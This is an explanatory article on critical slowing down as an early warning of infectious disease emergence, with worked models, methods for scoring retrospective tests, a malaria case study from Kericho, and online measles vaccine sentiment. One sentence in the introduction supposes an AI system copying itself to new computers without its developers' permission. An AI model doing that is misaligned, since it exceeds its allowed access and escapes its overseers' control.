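# Retrospective tests of critical slowing down in infectious disease surveillance data

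## Why case counts should fluctuate more, and more slowly, near the epidemic threshold

Critical slowing down is a system's slower recovery from small disturbances as it nears a threshold where its behaviour changes in kind. Infectious diseases have a threshold below which every outbreak dies out and above which an outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. Theory predicts that before a disease crosses this threshold, case counts will fluctuate more widely and each count will resemble the previous one more closely. A health agency that could detect those changes would have a warning without needing to know why the disease had begun to spread more easily. Researchers have tested the prediction on past records of malaria, measles, mumps, pertussis (whooping cough), dengue, plague and COVID-19, where the outcome is already known. The results have some bearing outside medicine,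 because similar arithmetic would apply to an AI system that could copy itself to new computers without its developers' permission.

### Chains of infection below the threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes under current conditions. It changes with vaccination, immunity, contact between people and the evolution of the pathogen. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. For a typical childhood infection in an unvaccinated population, O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, set R at 17. If vaccination protects a share p of the population, R falls to 17(1 − p), which drops below 1 once p passes about 94%. A small drop in p can then raise R considerably, for example from 0.68 to 0.85 when p falls from 96% to 95%.

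A disease with R below 1 keeps appearing in the records because travellers and animals keep introducing new cases. Each imported case can start a chain of infection, which epidemiologists call a "stuttering chain". The imported case causes R further cases on average, those cause R² more, and so on, so the whole chain, including the imported case, averages 1/(1 − R) cases. This average is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

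The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) considers measles endemic again once a single viral strain has kept one such chain going for 12 months or more in a country or region, according to its *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*. On 17 November 2026, PAHO withdrew elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because its commission had found endemic transmission in all three, as Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reported. CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026) reported that the United States had by then recorded more than 5,400 cases that year, over twice the 2025 total. PAHO's test can be met only after a chain has run for a year, whereas the statistics behind critical slowing down are meant to detect lengthening chains earlier, from case counts alone.

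### Longer chains, slower recovery

In the simplest model that captures this, imported cases arrive at rate h, and each infected person infects others at rate b and recovers at rate g. The average infectious period is therefore 1/g, and R = b/g. This model, called the birth–death–immigration process, can be solved exactly, which is one reason *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) bases its theory of warning signals on it.

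Suppose a busload of travellers brings in several extra cases at once. Each extra case disappears at rate g but meanwhile produces new ones at rate b, so the surplus shrinks at the net rate g − b, which equals g(1 − R). After a time t, the average fraction left is exp(−g(1 − R)t). The surplus halves in 1.4 infectious periods at R = 0.5 and in 6.9 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 it does not shrink at all, on average. Patients recover as fast as before, but the case count returns to its usual level more slowly because new infections replace cases almost as quickly as patients get well.

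Chains vary widely around these averages. Even at R = 0.9, more than half of all imports in this model infect nobody, and a few long chains raise the average. By a standard result, the probability that the chain from one import is still running after time t is (1 − R)/(exp(g(1 − R)t) − R). With an infectious period of two weeks, PAHO's 12 months equal 26 infectious periods. About one import in 900,000 would start a chain that long at R = 0.5, compared with about one in 125 at R = 0.9. A year-long chain can therefore occur below the threshold if there are enough imports, but is very unlikely far below it.

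### What the model predicts for the counts

If R stays constant for long enough, the number of people infected settles into steady fluctuation around an average. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the size of those fluctuations. Autocorrelation measures their persistence by correlating the number infected at one time with the number a fixed interval, or lag, earlier. For counts taken at regular intervals, the usual choice is lag-1 autocorrelation, which correlates each count with the one before it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

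The table gives the model's formulas and their values for a place that receives one import per infectious period, so that h = g.

| Quantity | Formula | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number infected | h/(g(1 − R)) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Variance | h/(g(1 − R)²) | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Autocorrelation at lag t (values for one infectious period) | exp(−g(1 − R)t) | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
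| Variance divided by mean | 1/(1 − R) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Coefficient of variation | √(g/h) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Variance grows fastest because cases come in clumps, one per transmission chain, and the clumps get bigger as R approaches 1. Most of the growth comes near the threshold. The variance rises by 21 between R = 0.5 and R = 0.8, and by another 75 between 0.8 and 0.9. The coefficient of variation stays flat all the way to the threshold because the standard deviation and the mean grow in proportion, so it is no use as a warning.

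The mean in the table's first row rises fivefold between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, which anyone can see by plotting the cases. A fair test of critical slowing down therefore has to measure what the variance adds to the plain count. Within this model, it adds nothing as long as imports and recovery hold steady, because the variance is the square of the mean multiplied by g/h.

Autocorrelation should be a better indicator than variance of how close a disease is to its threshold. If R stays at 0.5 and imports double, the mean rises from 2 to 4 and the variance from 4 to 8, though the disease is no nearer its threshold. The autocorrelation stays at 0.61, and the variance divided by the mean stays at 2. These two quantities depend on how well the disease spreads, not on how often it arrives, so in principle they can distinguish a chance run of imports from a real approach to R = 1.

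It is less clear whether that advantage survives in practice. In *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020) simulated a measles-like disease in five models, ranging from a textbook set of equations to a synthetic population of interacting individuals. In each, vaccine uptake among newborns fell to 70% over 15 years, crossing a threshold near 90% coverage. Autocorrelation rose before the threshold in all five models, which is good evidence that slowing down is not an artefact of very simple models. But one year before the threshold, the mean and the variance separated the approaching series from stable ones with scores between 0.75 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Autocorrelation and the variance divided by the mean scored between 0.67 and 0.81, so the mean did as well as any of the other statistics. The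 conditions were close to ideal for the mean, because falling vaccine uptake was the only slow change in the simulations, whereas real records also contain changes in travel and testing.

### From lakes and climate to disease

The idea is older than its use in epidemiology. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, credit Wissel with observing in 1984 that slowing down could show whether a system was approaching an abrupt change. The idea became widely known through a 2009 review in which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues collected examples from lakes, fisheries, past climates and epileptic seizures, and proposed rising variance and autocorrelation as generic warning signs.

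O'Regan and Drake applied the theory to infectious disease using two standard models, one in which people can catch the infection again after recovering and one in which recovery brings immunity. They simulated each model moving slowly through its threshold, 500 times in each direction. As vaccination drove a disease towards elimination, the indicators mostly detected the approaching threshold with high reliability. For emergence, when R rose towards 1 from below, they barely distinguished the approaching series from stable ones, scoring only slightly better than chance. In one simulation, outbreaks stayed small and sporadic for at least ten years after R had passed 1, so the visible take-off of an epidemic can be a poor guide to when the disease crossed its threshold.

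Part of the trouble was that the mathematics assumed small, symmetric fluctuations around a large number of infected people, whereas an emerging disease infects few. In the worked example at R = 0.5, nobody is infected a quarter of the time. Brett and colleagues therefore started in 2017 from imported cases and the chains of transmission they start, and their results were more encouraging. When R rose from 0 to 2 over 20 years or more in a simulated population of 1,000, the variance and the autocorrelation both climbed clearly before R reached 1. A single reading still gave only a rough estimate of R. For example, a variance of 40 was compatible with any R between about 0.8 and 1.1. They concluded that a monitor would need a sequence of readings.

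The indicators also do not always move in the expected direction. In O'Regan and Drake's model with immunity, variance fell as the disease neared elimination. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that how each indicator changes depends on the kind of transition. The choice of series matters as well. O'Dea and colleagues showed that for many vaccine-preventable diseases, the number of people infected shows slowing down, while the number still susceptible does not, because births and deaths replenish that group at their own slow pace. This helps surveillance, because surveillance systems count cases.

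### What has to hold

The predictions in the table depend on four assumptions, and real outbreaks strain all of them.

The formulas apply only if R drifts slowly, because they describe a population that has had time to adjust to its current R. That adjustment takes roughly 1/(g(1 − R)), which grows without limit as R approaches 1, so a drift slow enough at R = 0.5 may be too fast at R = 0.95. When R changes quickly, the indicators lag behind, and some may even fall.

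The system must also have settled at a low level, with too few infections to use up the supply of susceptible people. In Brett and colleagues' simulations, small populations and long-lasting immunity both weakened the signals, because chains of infection cannot grow long when they run out of people to infect. During an epidemic wave the system has not settled, and the indicators can give false alarms instead. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, show mathematically that variance can rise and recovery can slow with no threshold nearby. The numbers of infected and susceptible people affect each other unequally, so a disturbance can grow for a while before it dies away, even in a stable system. Looker and colleagues see this as a way to anticipate the peaks and troughs of waves, but it can mislead anyone who reads rising variance as proof that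 R is nearing 1. They add that the usual linear theory fails very close to the threshold, where the restoring force it relies on disappears. Regular seasonal swings seem to be a milder problem. *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* found that slowing down still precedes emergence when transmission varies through the year.

Disturbances must be small and frequent for the case counts to show how fast the population returns to its usual level. In the import model, the disturbances are a steady series of imported cases. If years pass between imports, most of the counts are zero and there is no recovery to measure. A single very large cluster can dominate the variance for as long as it stays in the calculation.

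Finally, reporting must be steady. If doctors test twice as many patients this year as last, the recorded mean and variance rise even if R does not change. Steady but incomplete reporting lowers the autocorrelation. Suppose that an infection lasts a week and that each weekly snapshot has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each infected person. The expected autocorrelation then rises from 0.11 at R = 0.5 to 0.48 at R = 0.9, compared with 0.61 and 0.90 for complete data. The rise remains, but noise can easily hide it in a short record. Wrong diagnoses blur the counts further, and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) treats them as a limit on the whole method. O'Regan and Drake's models left these problems out because they followed the number of people currently infected, not the case reports that health agencies collect. They named a demonstration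 in experimental or surveillance data as the most important open problem.

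## How a test on past case records is built and scored

A retrospective test takes a case record that ended in a known outbreak and checks whether the indicators rose beforehand. Most such tests follow a procedure from *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), a guide for ecologists. Analysts date the transition, keep only the part of the record before it and subtract the slow trend. They then compute each indicator in a rolling window, measure how steadily it rises, and compare that rise with what would be expected by chance. The choices analysts make at several of these steps can determine the result.

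### What the warning is for

Studies have tested warnings of three different events: R rising above 1, cases taking off, and cases peaking. They usually happen in that order, and the peak comes roughly when R drops back below 1. The theory of critical slowing down concerns only the first event.

Case records don't show that moment directly. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) estimated R in Europe from daily case reports, allowing for the delay between infection and report. *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) treated a sudden spike in cases as the boundary. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) targeted the take-off itself, fitting a smooth curve to daily cases to find where it began to climb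 significantly. Looker, Rock and Dyson have proposed using indicators to anticipate peaks.

A lead time means little unless the reader knows which event it is measured from. Suppose that R passes 1 on 1 March, cases take off on 1 April and peak on 1 June, and the alarm sounds on 20 March. The alarm comes 19 days after R passes 1, 12 days before cases take off and 73 days before they peak.

Whether a rising indicator counts as a hit or a false alarm can depend on which event the test uses. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) simulated a disease whose R passed 1 on a known day and used a program to locate the jump in infections. When they added random noise whose level did not depend on the number infected, the jump nearly always came after R passed 1. When the only randomness came from individual infections,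 recoveries, births and deaths, the jump came first in about 70% of runs. They scored a rising indicator as correct in a stretch of data ending at the jump and as a false positive in a stretch ending at R = 1. In one set of runs, variance rose in all the stretches ending at the jump and in 26% of those ending at R = 1, an excellent result by their rule. A test of critical slowing down would instead count the rises before R = 1 as hits, giving a poor hit rate of 26%.

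### From case counts to a trend

The data analyzed should end before the transition, because including the outbreak would itself raise the variance. This can leave very little data. Dablander and colleagues continued past R = 1 to the point where R was highest, partly because this gave the longest series.

Analysts next detrend the counts by subtracting a smoothed average and working with what remains. They do this because counts that climb steadily from 1 to 100 have a large variance and an autocorrelation close to 1 even if they never fluctuate around the trend. Dakos and colleagues smoothed over a span equal to 10% of their record. With a much narrower span, the average follows the fluctuations themselves, so subtracting it removes them. In their simulated example, the standard deviation rose strongly for most spans but fell for some of the narrowest. Detrending does not make the variance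 independent of the case count, because higher average counts come with wider fluctuations, which remain after the average is subtracted.

The usual rolling window covers half the record. With 120 monthly reports, the first window covers months 1 to 60, the next covers months 2 to 61, and so on, which gives 61 readings of each indicator. A window may end on the date it describes or be centred on it. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, used centred windows, which include reports from after that date. That is acceptable in a simulation study, but a health agency could not centre a window on the current month.

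The reporting interval also affects the indicators. When Brett and colleagues combined weekly measles reports from California into two-week and four-week totals, both the size of the variance and its trend before an outbreak changed. In their simulations, autocorrelation worked well only when each report covered more time than the gap between one case and the cases it causes. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, cite that study but recommend an interval shorter than the infectious period. This advice fits case reports badly because they count each case only once. If the interval is very short, a case and the cases it causes fall several reports apart, and neighbouring reports have little in common. The advice makes sense for counts of how many people are infected at a given moment, since many of the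 same people appear in consecutive counts.

Kendall's tau then reduces the readings to a single score. It compares every pair of readings, adding 1 if the later one is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower, and divides the total by the number of pairs. Suppose the variance in six successive windows is 4, 7, 6, 9, 15 and 12. The later reading is higher in 13 of the 15 pairs and lower in two (7 then 6, and 15 then 12), so tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Tau depends only on which reading in each pair is higher, so replacing the 15 with 1,500 would not change it.

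### Could chance have produced the trend?

Of the 720 possible orders of those six readings, 20 give a tau of 0.73 or more, a chance of about 3% if every order is equally likely. But the orders are not equally likely when the windows overlap. In the 120-month example, neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 months, and only the first and last windows have no month in common, so the 61 readings contain little more than two independent measurements. One unusually large cluster of cases raises the variance when it enters the window and keeps it high for the next five years, which makes the curve look smooth and convincing even if R never changed.

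Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured how window length affects the chance of a high tau in 400 simulated series that were not approaching a threshold. One series in ten exceeded a certain tau when the window was 5% of the record, and about four in ten did when it was half the record. They recommend a modified version of the Mann–Kendall test, a standard trend test. The modified version widens the range of tau expected from chance according to how strongly the readings depend on one another.

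The more common remedy is to build null series and run them through the same steps. The p-value is the share of null series that produce a tau as high as the real one. Harris and colleagues made null series by shuffling the months of the Kericho record. Shuffling keeps every monthly count but destroys all serial dependence, a serious drawback. In a stable disease with R at 0.8, cases stay above or below their average for several infectious periods at a time, and these spells create chance trends. Shuffled series lack such spells, so they tend to make an ordinary record look exceptional.

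Dakos and colleagues instead fitted an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, which computes each value from a few previous values and random shocks, and generated 1,000 series from it. Dablander and colleagues did the same for each European country. The generated series keep the average persistence of the original, but their shocks usually follow a bell curve. Real cases arrive in clumps, so the generated series may understate how much the variance changes by chance. Even a good null test can miss a real approach to a collapse. Dakos and colleagues knew that their simulated series ended in a collapse, and they had 970 readings before it. The rise in autocorrelation had a p-value of 0.001 or less, but the rise in standard deviation had a p-value of 0.073, above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

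A simulated epidemic in which R stays constant would keep both the persistence and the clumps. Brett and colleagues used this kind of null, which requires assuming how the disease spreads. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, in *How early can an upcoming critical transition be detected?* (2022), added a comparison with a disease that approaches elimination but levels off just short of it. A disease heading for elimination is harder to tell from one that levels off than from one that never changes, but the harder comparison is closer to the decision a health agency faces.

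A low p-value shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the trend. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs even though they have no critical transition.

Testing many indicators also makes a false positive more likely. Ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Real indicators are not independent, since most use the mean or the variance, so the actual chance is lower than 40% but still well above 5%. Harris and colleagues tested ten indicators and called for research on how to correct for this. Trying several window lengths and smoothing spans has the same effect if a study reports only the best combination. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the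 record and a wide range of smoothing spans, and showed all the results.

### From a trend to an alarm

A single tau for the whole record does not tell a health agency when it should have acted. For that, a study needs a rule that turns the indicators into a dated alarm. Southall and colleagues compared three such rules from earlier work:

- The alarm sounds when an indicator, or a sum of several, exceeds its own running average by two standard deviations.
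- Analysts recompute the p-value of tau with every new report, and the alarm sounds when it drops below 0.01.
- A program learns from simulated outbreaks how much weight to give each indicator, and the alarm sounds when the weighted sum passes a level chosen to minimise errors.

The alarm level strongly affects the rate of false positives. In experiments on collapsing populations, Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, got false positives more than 50% of the time with the alarm set at one standard deviation, and about 10% of the time at two. The stricter alarm still caught up to 65% of the collapses. Southall and colleagues cite an earlier study in which requiring two consecutive readings above the alarm level cut false positives from 13% to 7%. O'Brien and Clements used both precautions for COVID-19.

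A rule is scored on its sensitivity, the share of transitions that had a warning beforehand, and its false alarm rate, the share of records without a transition that had a warning anyway. Suppose three records that ended in an outbreak have tau values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and three that did not have values of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. A rule that gives a warning when tau is above 0.3 catches two of the three outbreaks and gives a false alarm on one of the other three records. Raising the threshold to 0.45 removes the false alarm and still catches the same two outbreaks, while lowering it to 0.15 catches all three outbreaks but gives one false alarm.

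The AUC summarises performance across all possible alarm levels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen record with a transition has a higher tau than a randomly chosen record without one. In this example there are nine such pairs, and the outbreak record has the higher tau in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC below 0.5 means a falling indicator is the better sign of a transition. The AUC does not reflect when an alarm would have come, and it can be high even if there are too many false alarms at any level an agency would want to use. It also requires many records of both kinds. A study of one outbreak in one place can yield a p-value and a lead time, but not a sensitivity or a false alarm rate.

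Delecroix and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of infectious disease and found that only one reported a false positive rate and ten reported a lead time. How much a false alarm or a missed event matters depends on the decision. Southall and colleagues point out that a false sign of elimination could lead an agency to lift controls too early, whereas for an emerging disease it is worse to miss an outbreak. A warning's value also depends on how rare outbreaks are.

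All of these scores benefit from hindsight. The analyst knows that an outbreak happened and ends the record just before it, and even setting the window to half the record's length requires knowing where the record ends. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of bird populations, notes that a wildlife manager, by contrast, does not know whether a crash is coming. A live monitoring system recomputes its indicators with every report, often for years in which nothing happens, and each report is another opportunity for a false alarm. Even when an alarm is correct, the indicators can show an approach to instability but not precisely when the change will come, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

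### How much data a test needs

The import model gives a rough idea of how long a record has to be. With one reading per infectious period, the autocorrelation is 0.61 at R = 0.5 and 0.82 at R = 0.8. By a standard approximation, an autocorrelation r estimated from n readings has a standard error of √((1 − r²)/n). The difference between estimates from two separate windows of n readings each has a standard error of √((1 − 0.61² + 1 − 0.82²)/n), or about 0.98/√n. The 0.21 difference in autocorrelation equals two standard errors when each window has about 86 readings.

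Telling R = 0.5 from R = 0.8 takes two windows of about 86 reporting intervals each, with each interval one infectious period long. Each window lasts 3.3 years for a disease with a two-week infectious period and 2.4 years for one with a ten-day infectious period. Even 2.4 years is far longer than the lull between Europe's first two COVID-19 waves. With 86 intervals per window, the measured difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% of the time takes about 170 intervals per window.

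Distinguishing R = 0.8 from R = 0.9 is harder because the autocorrelation rises only from 0.82 to 0.90. The same formula gives about 276 intervals per window, or more than ten years with a two-week infectious period. R also has to stay nearly constant within each window, which is less plausible for longer windows.

More frequent readings shorten the time needed only modestly, because the estimate depends mainly on having enough time for disturbances to arise and die away. With ten readings per infectious period, telling 0.5 from 0.8 would take about 64 infectious periods instead of 86, but would require 640 readings. Incomplete data lengthen the window needed, to at least 230 intervals if each reading catches only one infected person in ten.

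According to Delecroix and colleagues, studies of real outbreaks typically used 10 to 30 years of monthly reports, or about 120 to 360 readings. For a disease with an infectious period of a month, the two windows together need 172 readings, so the shorter records are too short and the longer ones suffice only for large changes in R. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit by simulation. When they thinned series from 20,000 readings to 2,000, tau still tended to be positive as the system moved towards its threshold. With 200 readings or fewer, positive and negative values were about equally common. The test was demanding because the system moved only part of the way to the threshold and ended far from it, but many disease records have no more than 200 readings.

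## Malaria in Kericho and online talk about measles in California

The tea estates of Kericho, in the highlands of western Kenya, have 137 monthly malaria counts leading up to an outbreak in April 1993. The series is short compared with the simulations just described, but the tea company's hospital served a population that stayed at about 50,000 workers and dependants, and its staff examined blood smears from suspected cases. Shanks, Hay and colleagues (2002), in *Meteorologic Influences on Plasmodium falciparum Malaria in the Highland Tea Estates*, found that malaria admissions rose significantly between 1966 and 1995 while total admissions did not change. Neither population growth nor a busier hospital can therefore explain the rise.

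Kericho also fits the import model unusually well. The district lies at 1,600 to 3,000 metres, and below 18°C almost no mosquito survives the 56 days that the parasite needs to develop inside it. In *Malaria in Kenya's Western Highlands* (2005), Shanks, Hay and colleagues attributed most of the district's malaria between 1960 and 1980 to people returning from the lowlands around Lake Victoria, where the disease is intense. Many tea pickers came from there and went home for a month each year. According to *Reemergence of epidemic malaria in the highlands of western Kenya* (1998), people had made the same journey by ox wagon for decades before the main road was built in the 1950s.

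Harris and colleagues treated growing resistance to chloroquine, the standard malaria drug, as the slow change that raised R. The data they analyzed start in December 1981, because earlier research had found the drug fully effective until then, and end in April 1993, when monthly cases reached about two and a half times the previous record.

### Ten indicators and one outbreak

Harris and colleagues detrended the counts and computed ten indicators in a 40-month window, long enough to keep malaria's yearly cycle from creating a trend. They then shuffled the months 10,000 times and put each shuffled series through the same steps. The table gives the results for the whole span.

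| Indicator | What it measures | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average number of cases | 1.00 | 0.157 |
| Autocovariance | How far neighbouring months move together, in cases squared | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| Variance | Size of the fluctuations | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Persistence from one month to the next | 0.74 | 0.064 |
| Decay time | How long a disturbance lasts, calculated from the autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.033 |
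| Variance divided by mean | Size of the clumps in which cases arrive | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation relative to the mean | 0.54 | 0.168 |
| First difference of variance | Change in the variance since the previous month | 0.46 | 0.153 |
| Skewness | Lopsidedness of the counts | 0.15 | 0.415 |
| Kurtosis | Weight of extreme counts | −0.02 | 0.505 |

Nine of the ten indicators rose. Three had p-values below 0.05 at the end of the span. Two others, the autocorrelation and the first difference of the variance, had p-values below 0.05 at some point in the last 96 months.

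A health agency would care most about when these signals appeared. To find out, Harris and colleagues recomputed the p-values every month from April 1985, using only the counts up to that month. In late 1987, about 65 months before the outbreak, only one of the ten indicators gave a signal, the first difference of the variance. The University of Georgia's *Ecologists detect warning signals of malaria outbreak* featured the 65-month figure. But the indicator's p-value rose again within a few months and stayed high until the end.

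The more lasting signals came later. The p-values for autocorrelation and decay time dropped quickly 24 months before the outbreak. Those for autocovariance and variance began to fall at the same time, but passed below 0.05 only 15 and 4 months before the outbreak, respectively. Four months of warning is much less than 65, but it is still useful for stocking drugs or spraying houses.

### How much the p-values can bear

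The mean has a tau of 1.00, the highest possible score, but a p-value of 0.157. About one in six shuffled series also had a mean that rose almost without interruption, because heavy smoothing makes such curves common even after shuffling has removed any real trend. Since tau cannot exceed 1, no ordering of these counts could have given the mean a p-value much below 0.157. The variance's lower p-value is therefore not evidence that it gave a better warning than the plain case count. A fair comparison would need a test of how far each one rose, because tau measures only how steadily it rose.

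Decay time and autocorrelation have the same tau because they rank the windows in the same order. But the p-value is 0.033 for decay time and 0.064 for autocorrelation, on opposite sides of the usual cutoff. This is probably because the formula for decay time treats every negative autocorrelation as zero. Shuffled series often have negative autocorrelations, so many of their decay times are tied at zero. These ties tend to pull the tau of the shuffled series towards zero, which makes the real record look more exceptional.

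The five indicators that gave signals also provide much less evidence than five independent ones would, because in effect only two quantities rose, the autocorrelation and the variance. Decay time is a rescaled autocorrelation, autocovariance is roughly the autocorrelation multiplied by the variance, and the first difference is computed from the variance.

Shuffled series are a lenient comparison in any case, and here they also lack malaria's seasons. Harris and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests either. Checking ten indicators in each of 96 months produces 960 p-values, and about 48 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance even if shuffled series were a perfect model of a stable disease. These would tend to come in runs, because each month's result depends on almost the same data as the last, and a run can easily be mistaken for a lasting signal.

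Harris, Hay and Drake checked whether their own choices had produced the result. *Data from* (2024), their archive of the study's data and results, includes p-values for outbreak dates from April 1992 to April 1994 and for windows of 35 to 45 months. They reported that changing the window made little difference, as did replacing Kendall's tau with another measure of trend. The result therefore does not depend on a single window length, although 35 to 45 months is a narrow range. The checks do not address the shuffling or the number of tests.

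They also don't go back far enough to settle when malaria crossed its threshold. Harris and colleagues chose April 1993 because of the spike in cases, without estimating R. But Shanks and colleagues found that yearly epidemics had begun in 1990 at the plantation whose inpatient records, like the series Harris and colleagues used, go back to 1965. They found epidemic peaks as early as 1981 at the neighbouring plantation. *Temperature and Malaria Trends in Highland East Africa* (Stern, Gething and colleagues, 2011) instead dated the resurgent epidemics from 1994, and the highest monthly count up to 1995 was 269 cases in August 1994.

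If malaria could already sustain itself during the transmission season in 1990, the drop in p-values in the spring of 1991 came after the threshold was crossed. The rising variance and autocorrelation would then partly reflect the first yearly epidemics, which were plainly visible in the case counts. Of the signals that Harris and colleagues reported, only the brief one in late 1987 would have come before the threshold.

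### Drug resistance, climate and hospital admissions

The case for a slow approach to the threshold rests on the history of chloroquine. Epidemiologists have long disagreed about how much of the resurgence the drug's failure explains. Shanks and colleagues pointed out that Kericho's decades of low malaria roughly matched the period when chloroquine worked. In 1985, parasites in the neighbouring district of Nandi were still sensitive to it. By 1996, it failed to clear half of the infections in children within a week.

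In 2002, heavy rain after two dry years brought epidemic malaria to one plantation and the surrounding district, but not to the adjacent plantation, which had replaced chloroquine as its first-line drug in 1999. This natural comparison is suggestive but imperfect, since the plantation with the epidemic had also changed drugs by the middle of 2000.

The main rival explanation is a warmer climate. Shanks and colleagues (2002) found no significant trend in temperature or rainfall at Kericho between 1966 and 1995, and concluded that climate change had not caused the resurgence. Omumbo, Lyon and colleagues challenged this in *Raised temperatures over the Kericho tea estates* (2011), using quality-controlled daily readings from the local weather station. After correcting for the station's move in 1986 to a site about 200 metres lower, they found warming of about 0.2°C per decade from 1979 to 2009.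 They attributed the earlier disagreement largely to temperature maps that estimated Kericho's values from too few stations.

Stern and colleagues, including Shanks and Hay, then applied a single method to the competing data sets and found that the evidence for warming depended on the data set and the period. In the new station series, the trend from 1979 to 1995 was significant only after they removed the seasonal cycle, but the trend to 2009 was clear with or without that step. They also noted that malaria at Kericho had since fallen back to a low level. Warming alone cannot explain the whole history, although better drugs could have hidden its effect in the later years.

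Warming and drug resistance may both have contributed. Alonso, Bouma and Pascual (2010), in *Epidemic malaria and warmer temperatures in recent decades*, simulated malaria in the region with and without the observed warming. In the simulations, warming significantly increased cases from the 1970s to the 1990s, but the epidemics were typically smaller than the real ones. Artzy-Randrup, Alonso and Pascual (2010), in *Transmission Intensity and Drug Resistance in Malaria Population Dynamics*, argued that warming probably helped resistant parasites spread faster. *Testing a multi-malaria-model ensemble against 30 years of data* adds three other causes: travel to and from the lowlands, changes in mosquito populations and, to a lesser extent, declining regional health services.

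The theory of critical slowing down applies whether resistance or warming raised R, provided that R rose slowly. Weather complicates the test, however, because a few unusually wet or warm seasons in a row can make case counts more variable and more persistent without moving the disease permanently closer to its threshold.

Drug resistance may also have changed which infections led to hospital admission, and the archived series consists of inpatients. The share of malaria inpatients who died rose from 1.3% in the 1960s to 6% in the 1990s, and Shanks and colleagues listed greater severity as one possible reason for the rise in admissions. Harris and colleagues argued that errors in the records were unlikely to have changed systematically, because the population eligible for care stayed constant, but a growing share of infections in that population could still have ended in admission.

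Such a change would raise the recorded mean, variance and autocorrelation. In the earlier example, where each weekly snapshot catches one infected person in ten, the expected autocorrelation at R = 0.5 was 0.11. If each snapshot caught three in ten, the expected autocorrelation would be 0.28 at the same R.

### A tipping point in opinion

In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (2017), Pananos, Bury and colleagues looked for critical slowing down in what people wrote and searched for online. They studied the years around a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Vaccination among the state's kindergarten children had been declining since 2010.

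In their model, public support for vaccination collapses past a threshold. People copy one another's views. Social pressure of strength δ favours whichever view is more common, while the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease, ω, discourages vaccination. When nearly everyone supports vaccination and there is no measles, a small group of opponents shrinks at the rate κ(δ − ω), where κ is the speed at which people copy each other. This rate plays the same role as g(1 − R) in the import model. It falls to zero at the threshold, where the perceived risk equals the social pressure.

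The theory also predicts that the indicators will rise before an outbreak and fall after it. They should fall because an outbreak frightens people and makes the vaccine seem less risky by comparison, which can pull the population back from the tipping point.

To test this, Pananos and colleagues collected tweets about measles and vaccination from March 2011 to October 2016. One set held 27,906 tweets with GPS coordinates in the United States. Paid online workers classified 10,926 of these as for vaccination, 2,136 as against and the rest as neither. Two much larger sets relied on the location in users' profiles. A trained program classified about 884,000 US tweets as for vaccination and 660,000 as against, including 113,000 for and 102,000 against from California. The team also used Google searches for "measles" and "MMR", the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, in California and nationally from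 2011 to 2015.

The analysis left out the burst of tweets between 22 January and 14 February 2015, when the outbreak dominated the news, and measured trends in daily counts before and after it. The table gives the direction of each indicator before the outbreak.

| Indicator | For vaccination, California | For vaccination, US (two sets) | Against vaccination (all three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Rose | Rose in both | Rose in all three |
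| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Rose | Rose in one | Rose in one |
| Coefficient of variation | Rose | Rose in one | Fell in all three |

In California's pro-vaccine tweets, all three indicators rose before the outbreak and fell after it, as predicted. The other data fit the prediction less closely, and across all 18 combinations, the indicator rose before the outbreak in 11. Pananos and colleagues had not expected the coefficient of variation to fall in anti-vaccine tweets, but it also fell in their model, because the average number of opponents grows faster than the fluctuations around it. Google searches mostly rose and fell as predicted, more strongly in California than nationally.

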